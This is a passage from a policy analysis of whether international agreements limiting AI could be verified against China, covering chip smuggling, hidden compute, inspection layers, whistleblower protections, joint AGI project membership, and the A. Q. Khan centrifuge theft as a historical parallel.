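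The low end of this range is the best supported, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An earlier paper, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, but the newer range is proportionally much narrower. It is still too wide to tell whether smuggling has seriously weakened the controls or largely defeated them.

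In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That might be fair as a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but it is hard to defend as a share of China's computing capacity, because the documented cases alone equal about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself.

Much of the evidence of chip smuggling comes from China's own records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) points out that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China. The smugglers had to deceive the countries the chips passed through, but had no reason to deceive Chinese customs. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records, together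 with company data and South-East Asian trade data, to trace restricted chips to Chinese users, including universities. If China agreed to limit its chips, these records would be a poor guide, because the Chinese government would then have a reason to falsify them.

Chinese companies rent some of the chips they use over the internet from data centres abroad, which satellite pictures of China would not show. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean supplier, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

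### What nobody can photograph

Satellites cannot photograph an algorithm or a trained model, so outsiders depend on what Chinese researchers publish or say. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that Washington and its allies have no dependable way to follow China's progress in AI. Its main evidence was the shock in the West when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a model close to the best American ones.

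Hannas was once the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, so he knows what the government used to collect. He and his colleagues also continue to call for more spending on such work, and they draw their conclusion from DeepSeek's success without having tested it. The DeepSeek case supports a narrower claim than it might seem to, because most Western observers had overlooked public information rather than been denied it. DeepSeek had published papers about its methods and released its models for anyone to download.

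The rest of their report describes a project to develop general AI in the city of Wuhan, where state institutes plan to let AI systems learn by running parts of the economy and simulating the population. Almost everything in the report comes from public Chinese sources, including city government notices, local newspapers and the institutes' own websites. The sources even give the capacity of the city's main AI computing centre and the number of companies using it. Chinese local governments like to advertise their achievements, so a foreigner who reads Chinese can learn a great deal from what they publish. The same sources reveal little about military work. The province says the neighbouring supercomputing centre serves national defence, but the report found no details of how.

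Outsiders may learn even the size of a company's computing clusters only through a leak. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computers, its training methods and the quality of Huawei's equipment. Outside analysts had little to compare until the leak gave them his remarks to set beside technical papers and supply-chain data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing capacity unless cloud companies must identify their customers.

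China has made such disclosures riskier. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Anyone who went had to report the plan beforehand and brief officials afterwards. A few weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. China had already widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, which could include almost anything about an advanced AI laboratory.

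Travel restrictions matter because personal contact was useful in the earlier cases. Pasechnik escaped from Biopreparat during a business trip to Paris, and Gomberg learned about Dimona by talking to Israeli scientists. A researcher who cannot leave China can still contact a journalist, as the chip engineers' story suggests, but cannot easily defect or be interviewed somewhere safe.

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which the leading American companies seldom do. This gives outsiders a good idea of what a company could do when it trained a model, but not of what it has built since.

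### The doctors in Wuhan

The early weeks of COVID-19 are the best recent test of whether Chinese citizens can expose something officials want to hide. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned former classmates in a private online group about seven patients with an illness like SARS, which had killed hundreds of people in 2003. Screenshots of his message spread that evening. By the next day World Health Organization staff had found a notice from Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in the city.

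The authorities began suppressing information at once. Police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a statement that his comments were false. The same day, the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission, as the Chinese magazine *Caixin* later revealed. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had the virus's genome by 5 January. He released it on 11 January without official approval, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

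Foreigners heard about the COVID-19 outbreak within a day and had the virus's genome within two weeks, but they waited longer for the most important fact, that people were infecting one another. On 14 January 2020, the head of China's health commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to internal papers that the Associated Press obtained. The government did not confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January, and by then travellers had already carried the virus abroad.

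Information got out far faster than it had from Sverdlovsk, where the first report of the anthrax outbreak took about six months to reach a foreign newspaper. Phones and private chat groups explain much of the difference. The doctors were also passing on what they had seen at work and had no reason to consider it a state secret, whereas an engineer in a classified AI laboratory would know that their work was secret.

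An epidemic is also easier to expose than a secret programme, because new patients keep appearing whatever officials say. The origin of the virus is a closer parallel to a secret programme, because China controls the laboratory records and early samples that hold the evidence. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization said it still could not rule out either an animal source or a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the data the group had requested, despite more than five years of international pressure.

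The consequences for those who spoke out varied. Li caught the virus and died in February 2020. After public anger, the police withdrew their reprimand and apologised to his family. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed conditions in Wuhan, was sentenced to four years in prison that December. Anyone in China thinking of exposing a secret would have learned that public sympathy can sometimes restore a reputation but offers little protection from the police.

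### The Chinese case against transparency

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. If two countries reveal the same facts about their forces, the stronger loses little, while the weaker shows its rival what to attack. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s in 2024, compared with an estimated 3,700 warheads for the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021) quotes China's position that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities in nuclear disarmament".

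The silo fields show why the argument has some merit. If 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles, an attacker that does not know which ones has to target all 320. Truthfully declaring the loaded ones would cut the number of targets by more than two-thirds. Khrushchev had a similar reason to refuse Open Skies.

Yet China could reveal some things without giving away targets. In 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 warheads, which did not tell an attacker where they were. China's claim to be the weaker side is also becoming less convincing as its forces grow. When the Pentagon reported on the loaded silos, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, did not discuss the details and accused Washington of seeking a "pretext" to upgrade its own nuclear forces, according to The Edge Singapore. The Soviet Union kept objecting to inspections long after it considered itself America's equal, and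 China may do the same.

The argument is stronger in AI because China is still behind in computing capacity. Washington would learn from an honest inventory of Chinese chips how many had been smuggled and which export controls to tighten. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing has objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up, even while the two governments continue their talks on AI. China's refusal to declare its chips under an agreement would therefore be only weak evidence that it was running a forbidden project.

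American companies are secretive about their best work too. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released. Chinese analysts could not examine those models, but people inside the companies had spoken to a reporter, so the analysts could read about the models and employees' fears that they were unsafe. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the leaked DeepSeek transcript, which recorded the company's founder rather than a worried employee.

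## Could a state hide an AI project under an agreement to limit AI?

A state that had agreed to limit AI would find it very hard to hide a data centre as large as today's biggest. It might hide ten thousand chips for some months, though, and a small research group for much longer.

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed proposal for an agreement to limit AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their draft would stop the most powerful AI from advancing, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is specific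 enough to show where a state might succeed in cheating.

### Finding and following the chips

The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. The total for a training run roughly indicates how capable the model could be. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

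These limits would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could not quickly train anything forbidden.

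Governments would start by comparing owners' reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. They would also look for buildings with unexplained heat or electricity use, and send inspectors. The drafters suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one. They expect clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Satellites and electricity data help much less with clusters smaller than 10,000, so governments would rely mainly on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and black-market informants to find those.

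Sales records are a weaker source in China than this plan implies. Nvidia could show inspectors its sales records, but the Chinese government can instruct the companies that hold the records for Chinese-made chips, and smugglers don't report their sales.

New chips should be easier to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses ASML's machines to make around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the special memory those processors need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking depends on the supply chain staying in the hands of a few companies, and the secret prototype in Shenzhen suggests that China is working to change that.

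Inspectors would then have to check what the known chips were doing. Running a finished model, called inference, would be legal, but training a large new one would not. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange much more data than inference did, so slow cables between chips would allow inference but largely prevent training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

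Military and intelligence data centres would get fewer visits by foreigners and more automatic checks than other data centres. This is meant to make the agreement acceptable, but a government that wanted to cheat would know to put its project there.

The rule on challenge inspections is a more serious weakness. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to let the team in within 24 hours of the order, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving. But an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a right that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do not have.

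A complete register of chips would also be a list of targets. The drafters want chips in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if a government breaks the agreement, and the draft agreement allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Khrushchev objected to aerial photography for the same reason. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a fair precedent, but both countries also had submarines at sea that could survive an attack on those bases, while a state that declared all its chips would have no comparable reserve.

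### How much might escape

One of the drafters has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stressed that nobody knows. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a secret project ran its chips at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, each would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows how much computation a single project could perform with all the hidden chips.

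| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Training in 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Multiple of the legal limit | 35 | 1,700 |
| Time to reach the legal limit | about 3 days | about 83 minutes |
| Power for the chips alone | 7 megawatts | 350 megawatts |

Even the smaller stock could train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times over. Comparing either stock with the best models of late 2026 is harder because companies seldom publish how much compute they used for training, but the largest data centre gives a rough upper limit. Epoch AI's figures imply that this data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of nearly 1.2 million H100s, which at the same speed could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The larger hidden stock could perform more than 40 per cent of that,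 enough to compete near the frontier. The smaller one could perform less than 1 per cent, so a project that relied on it would need much better methods to keep up.

These figures probably overstate what any one government could do, because the guess covers hidden chips everywhere, including gaming chips in private hands. The drafter also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out. But the upper figure may be too low if Beijing chooses to cheat, because Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China already exceeds that figure. Under the agreement, the Chinese government would be responsible for finding the smuggled chips, and it might prefer to keep some.

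The larger stock would be very hard to hide in one place because it needs so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Half a million of them would need 350 megawatts before cooling, more than the Horinger site can supply to its computers. To hide them, a government would have to spread them over about fifty sites of 10,000 chips, or 500 sites of 1,000. Every extra site needs builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk, and training one model across many sites is harder. The draft agreement would ban research into making this easier. Ten thousand chips, however, need only seven megawatts before cooling, an ordinary load for a factory.

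Inspectors would also have to be quick. A secret project with 10,000 chips would exceed the legal limit in about three days and could finish a large model in 100 days, about as long as outsiders took to notice the third Chinese silo field. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that catches a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors have a better opportunity earlier, while the state is collecting chips and fitting out a building.

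### Which layers need an open society

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether owners describe their declared work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether anyone uses declared chips for undeclared work, and whether there are large undeclared clusters. A cheater can choose the kind of violation that inspectors are worst at detecting, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting that kind.

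Their six layers of verification differ in how far they rely on people being free to speak, and on the host's consent.

| Layer | Needs people who dare to speak | Needs the host's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | No | Yes |
| Devices that tap data passing between chips | No | Yes |
| Sensors on chips, such as power meters | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | To work well |
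| Interviews with staff | Yes | Yes |
| National intelligence | For human sources | No |

The sensor layer lets inspectors check declared computing jobs without relying on a free press. They estimate from power use how many operations the chips have performed, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. They also rerun samples of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, so that the owner cannot pass off one job as another. These computers can report only a yes or no, which keeps the owner's models and data secret.

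The main limit of power readings is that they give only an approximate count of chips. At a site the size of Colossus 2, an error of 1 per cent would equal nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the low end of the guess about hidden chips. A state might therefore do better to divert a small share of the capacity of a huge legal data centre than to build a secret one. Narrowing the error could mean fitting a sensor to every chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

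Sensors also reveal nothing about undeclared chips. Chips that work only with a valid licence could help, but most existing chips lack a secure licensing mechanism. To answer the fourth question, inspectors would have to rely mainly on records of who has owned each chip, on satellites, on intelligence and on people. Baker and colleagues count satellites as a supplement rather than a full layer of verification, because a state could disguise a data centre or divide the work among small ones. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and break into computers in a closed society as well as in an open one, but they would find it harder to recruit spies in a closed society.

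Once the technical layers exist, they would remove much of a closed state's advantage at declared sites, but the state would keep most of its advantage elsewhere.

### When the layers fail together

Six layers are reassuring only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If the layers are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of exposure is about 88 per cent.

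Now suppose each layer's chance of exposing the project depends on how good the state's security service is, and outsiders think the service is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre. Each layer has a 5 per cent chance against an excellent service and a 55 per cent chance against a mediocre one, so the average is still 30 per cent. But the six layers together expose the project 26 per cent of the time against an excellent service and 99 per cent of the time against a mediocre one, which averages to only 63 per cent. Adding six more layers of the same kind would raise the chance of exposure from 88 to 99 per cent if the layers were independent, but only from 63 to 73 per cent if they all depend on the quality of the security service.

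In a closed state, the layers of verification could fail together for several reasons. The same security service could vet the engineers, prepare them for interviews, look for spies and decide which rooms inspectors see. If the state's own companies made the chips, the state might also weaken their security features.

Defeating the technical layers can also make a project easier to detect, because a government needs specialists to do it, and each of them is another person who might talk. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number of hardware security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. Inspectors could get to know a community of that size and notice when several of its members took jobs they would not discuss. If at least one of them was willing to speak, the layers together would catch more than the simple sum suggests.

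### Protecting people from their own government

Encrypted messages are not enough to protect an informant whose government has put a camera in the office or tampered with the computer, so Baker and colleagues suggest face-to-face meetings. Inspectors would secure a building near an AI company's offices, and the agreement would require the company to send relevant staff there regularly. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a visit in which somebody reported a crime would look like any other. Inside, an employee could read the company's declarations on a screen hidden from both the company's and the inspectors' representatives, and then tell the inspectors privately whether the declarations were true.

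The draft agreement would offer informants and their families asylum and safe-conduct papers, and any retaliation against them would itself be a violation. Scher suggests paying informants, following the example of the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The compulsory visits are a clever way to protect staff at a declared company, but they do much less for people in a secret project, because the government would leave them off the list. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check the list against publications and social media, and that people on it might mention a colleague who is missing from it. A famous researcher's disappearance would attract attention, but a recent graduate's probably would not, and staff could also use false names, as the engineers in Shenzhen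 did.

The other protections also depend on the government that the informant fears. Asylum helps only someone who can leave, preferably with their family. If China punished an informant, the complaint would go to a council on which China had a veto. The draft would also let a researcher's home government oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. Iraq's use of government interpreters in the 1990s shows how a state could abuse that oversight.

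### Research that needs few chips

Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. According to the drafters, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years under an agreement, 10,000 hidden chips could do work that required 270,000 at the start.

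The draft would therefore ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. Governments would track people with the relevant skills, let foreigners interview them, and accept American and Chinese auditors inside former AI laboratories. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Tracking a few hundred well-known people is feasible even in a closed country, at least until it trains new experts.

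The experiments themselves would be much harder to detect. Peter Barnett, one of the drafters, examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing power than 8 H100s. About two-thirds needed less than 16, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, so perfect enforcement of the chip rules would have blocked only about a third. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

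However, people in the industry report that many ideas work in a small test and then fail in a large model, so researchers have to test them on more chips. Under the draft, any run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips could use only methods from an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of forbidden research. That would be an obstacle for a university group or a small company, but a government with 10,000 hidden chips could test its ideas on those without showing anyone the code.

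Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI companies, and another five to chips that inspectors already monitor. They include automatic code review, on-site auditors, and checks on whether new models are better than they should be. Three more are meant to prevent the creation or spread of dangerous models and methods.

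Only eight of the methods are aimed at secret projects. They include search warrants approved by an international judge, sting operations, and lie detectors, which Scher admits scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective of the eight, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The best available methods for detecting secret projects, the violation that matters most here, are therefore old ones, and a closed society makes at least whistleblowing less effective.

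Scher also guesses that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. It is plausible for companies and academics, who would lose their funding and might go to prison. But a state would not prosecute its own project, which could also hire people the ban had put out of work.

Automating AI research would make a secret project harder to detect. While people do the research, a state has to hide experts as well as chips. Once AI systems can do most of it, the project mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model, so fewer people could defect or talk to a journalist. Some people would still know, including the officials who ordered the project and the technicians who kept the data centre running. Scher thinks AI would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time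 any agreement took effect.

The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. The draft acknowledges that once models can do so, inspectors will have to control how people use them as well as how people train new ones. Any agreement reached now would probably need those more intrusive controls from the start.

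### The sceptics

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues in its online journal that calls for an international agreement on AI are premature. He says Cold War arms control rested on a fear both sides shared after a world war and the Cuban missile crisis, and he sees nothing similar today. He suspects China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China was always careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. He also thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that will last, and he would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

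Lewis's argument about limits is well supported. If training methods kept improving at the recent rate, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that had previously needed nine times as much compute, about twice the total used to train DeepSeek-R1. The draft agreement relies on its research ban to prevent this, but the ban is the part inspectors would find hardest to check. The agreement would also let its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless Washington and Beijing both approved it. Lewis's view that China seems unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously fits less well with the talks of 2026.

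Some American sceptics would talk to China but expect little from the talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. These controls reduce the number of chips that China could hide, but they also encourage smuggling and a separate Chinese supply chain, both of which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

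Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement less likely. To confirm that a training run was legal, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same facts reveal how fast a country could expand its computing in a crisis, and future AI systems may extract still more from the stored records. A government that worries about this will release less information. The other side then has more doubts, and opponents of the agreement there demand stricter checks, which worry the first government more.

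Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected country can see exactly what information leaves the site. Baker and colleagues try to do this with their proposed yes-or-no reports. So far researchers have tested the idea on six narrow tasks, which falls far short of protecting a whole system against a hostile intelligence service.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk, which is much less than any of these plans requires. China announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The United States was slower to commit publicly, and had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

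China and the US went a little further after a three-day summit in Washington in September, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and scheduling a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). As announced, neither step limits what either country may build or gives anyone a right to inspect it. A working channel could still be useful later, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before making an accusation.

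The drafters outline six stages leading to their agreement and beyond it. The second stage includes secure channels between senior officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on a ban come in the third. Washington and Beijing have therefore begun the easiest part of the second stage.

Researchers from the United States and China have begun working together on the technical questions. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out three complementary approaches to checking promises about AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

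An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts do similar work for AI before their governments take fixed positions, testing what each method can detect and what secrets it gives away. He adds that AI is moving too fast for this work to take twenty years.

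## Autocratic members of a joint AGI project

An autocratic member of a joint AGI project could steal the project's methods and models and hide work of its own. But it would probably get less from a secret programme than from the open one it would run if the other governments excluded it, unless it took home the project's model weights or research far ahead of its own.

### Who could join

MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, written for Forethought, copies much of its structure from Intelsat, a consortium that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine democracies would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could join later by buying shares and accepting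 the rules. MacAskill explicitly proposes inviting China, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept that. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its chip factories, because including it might make it harder for China to join.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that have verifiably stayed within the training limit and not attacked a member, would share 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members and to companies, which would not vote. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together the founders would hold 67 per cent, just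 over the threshold, so even if China bought every share on sale and won over every country outside the founding group, it could not block a decision that all the founders supported.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. He points out that a government with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the shared one while its own caught up. MacAskill's voting weights largely address this worry, because such a government would need the support of at least one founder. But China might well decline to pay up to 23 per cent of the bill without getting a veto.

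Brundage wants the United States to lead his version from the start and every country to join eventually. He thinks the members would soon have to address the question of China, given its strength in AI and Taiwan's place in the chip supply chain.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its founders would be European countries and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most closely guarded models, while partial members would get only cloud products and less sensitive research. The admission rules could require democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with higher standards for full members, so an autocracy could probably hope for partial membership at best.

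*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to regime type. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. This excludes the United States and China because of their size. The plan mentions safeguarding democratic values but sets no explicit test, so a rich autocracy with enough researchers might qualify.

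MacAskill also considers a project led by the United Nations. He thinks it would be more legitimate than the project he proposes and more likely to include China, but that it would be less feasible, more prone to deadlock in the Security Council, and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments.

The European and bridge-power plans do not aim to create the world's only developer of advanced AI, so a member that also trained its own models would be competing with the project but not cheating. MacAskill's plan does aim for a monopoly, at least for a while, so its members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved and could check that the model would be unable to automate much of AI research.

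This ban would still let a member run a substantial national programme in the open, and use it to train the staff and test the methods for a secret one. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft agreement to prevent superintelligence. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, would need nearly a year at 40 per cent of full speed to reach the project's limit. The project could, and probably would have to, lower the limit as methods improved.

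### The organisation China has founded

Many autocracies have joined an AI organisation that China leads. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Others signed soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Iran and Belarus but also democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. The United States, Britain and the European Union have not joined.

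WAICO is not a joint AGI project, as none of its listed tasks is to build a frontier model together. The agreement restricts the organisation to civilian AI and opens membership to every state without criteria, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, helping members build skills, aligning technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. It is also supposed to strengthen scientific cooperation, and SESEC mentions "joint research", but as a way of helping developing countries catch up.

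Joint development could still come later, since the agreement allows the organisation to earn money from "cooperative projects", but there is little sign of it so far. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly grouping together things China was already doing with individual countries. The most concrete promise at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (Hajdari, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, 2026).

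WAICO matters here mainly because it gives China an alternative to Forethought's project, which would shut uncooperative countries out of trade in AI with its members. If the project shut China out, China could turn to the 36 other members of WAICO, which was set up partly to match AI suppliers with customers. Most of these countries have little advanced technology to offer, so they could not replace ASML or Nvidia as suppliers, but they could buy what China makes.

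### What membership gives a cheat, and what it exposes

Knowledge of methods would be the easiest thing for a member to take. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies protect their methods mostly by secrecy rather than patents. An engineer who remembers how a method works has therefore already taken most of what matters. It would also be hard to say when this became theft. Petropoulos and colleagues list scientists bringing techniques back to their home institutions as a benefit of membership, and one of those institutions could be a secret programme.

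A member could also gain from using the project's models, even if it never saw their weights. It could have a model write code and plan experiments for a secret effort, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers. The project could limit and monitor such use, but a member that had paid for access would want to use the models heavily.

Forethought would let members buy chips at least as good as the H100, a right it does not list for non-members in good standing. Given American export controls, this might be China's best reason to join. Buying chips legally would also provide cover of the kind Iraq got from its research centre at Tuwaitha. A legal shipment of 100,000 chips would attract less suspicion than a smuggled one, and inspectors would then have to find out whether 10,000 of them had been diverted.

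In return, a member would expose more of itself, because it would have to declare its large data centres and foreigners would get to know its best people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, few enough for inspectors to check that they are not working on something secret. It also suggests tracking spending, because a covert project would have to buy a lot of equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce agreements themselves, expects intelligence agencies to watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour.

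Colleagues on a joint project are well placed to notice when someone is moved to secret work. Someone who has worked beside a Chinese engineer for two years will wonder why she has stopped answering messages, and may have a good idea what kind of project could use her skills. But a government could send its second-best people and keep its best at home. Soviet virologists worked with foreigners on the smallpox eradication campaign for years, and this did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

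The gains and the exposure would be smaller in Forethought's version. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work, and put its data centres in the founding countries. The plan does not give later members a right to send staff. China would be more like a shareholder than a laboratory partner, which would limit what it could learn but also give the other members few chances to get to know its researchers.

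### Khan and Urenco

The best-known theft from a shared project benefited a country outside the project. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at a Dutch engineering laboratory in 1972. It was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company whose centrifuge design Iraq later obtained too. In 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. That autumn he spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge.

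Khan's colleague Frits Veerman grew suspicious of him and warned his superiors. In 1975 the laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work, and that December he left for Pakistan and did not return. He took centrifuge designs with him and knew which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Dutch authorities suspected Khan before he left. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked them not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. If so, this was another case in which a government learned of a violation and did not stop it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

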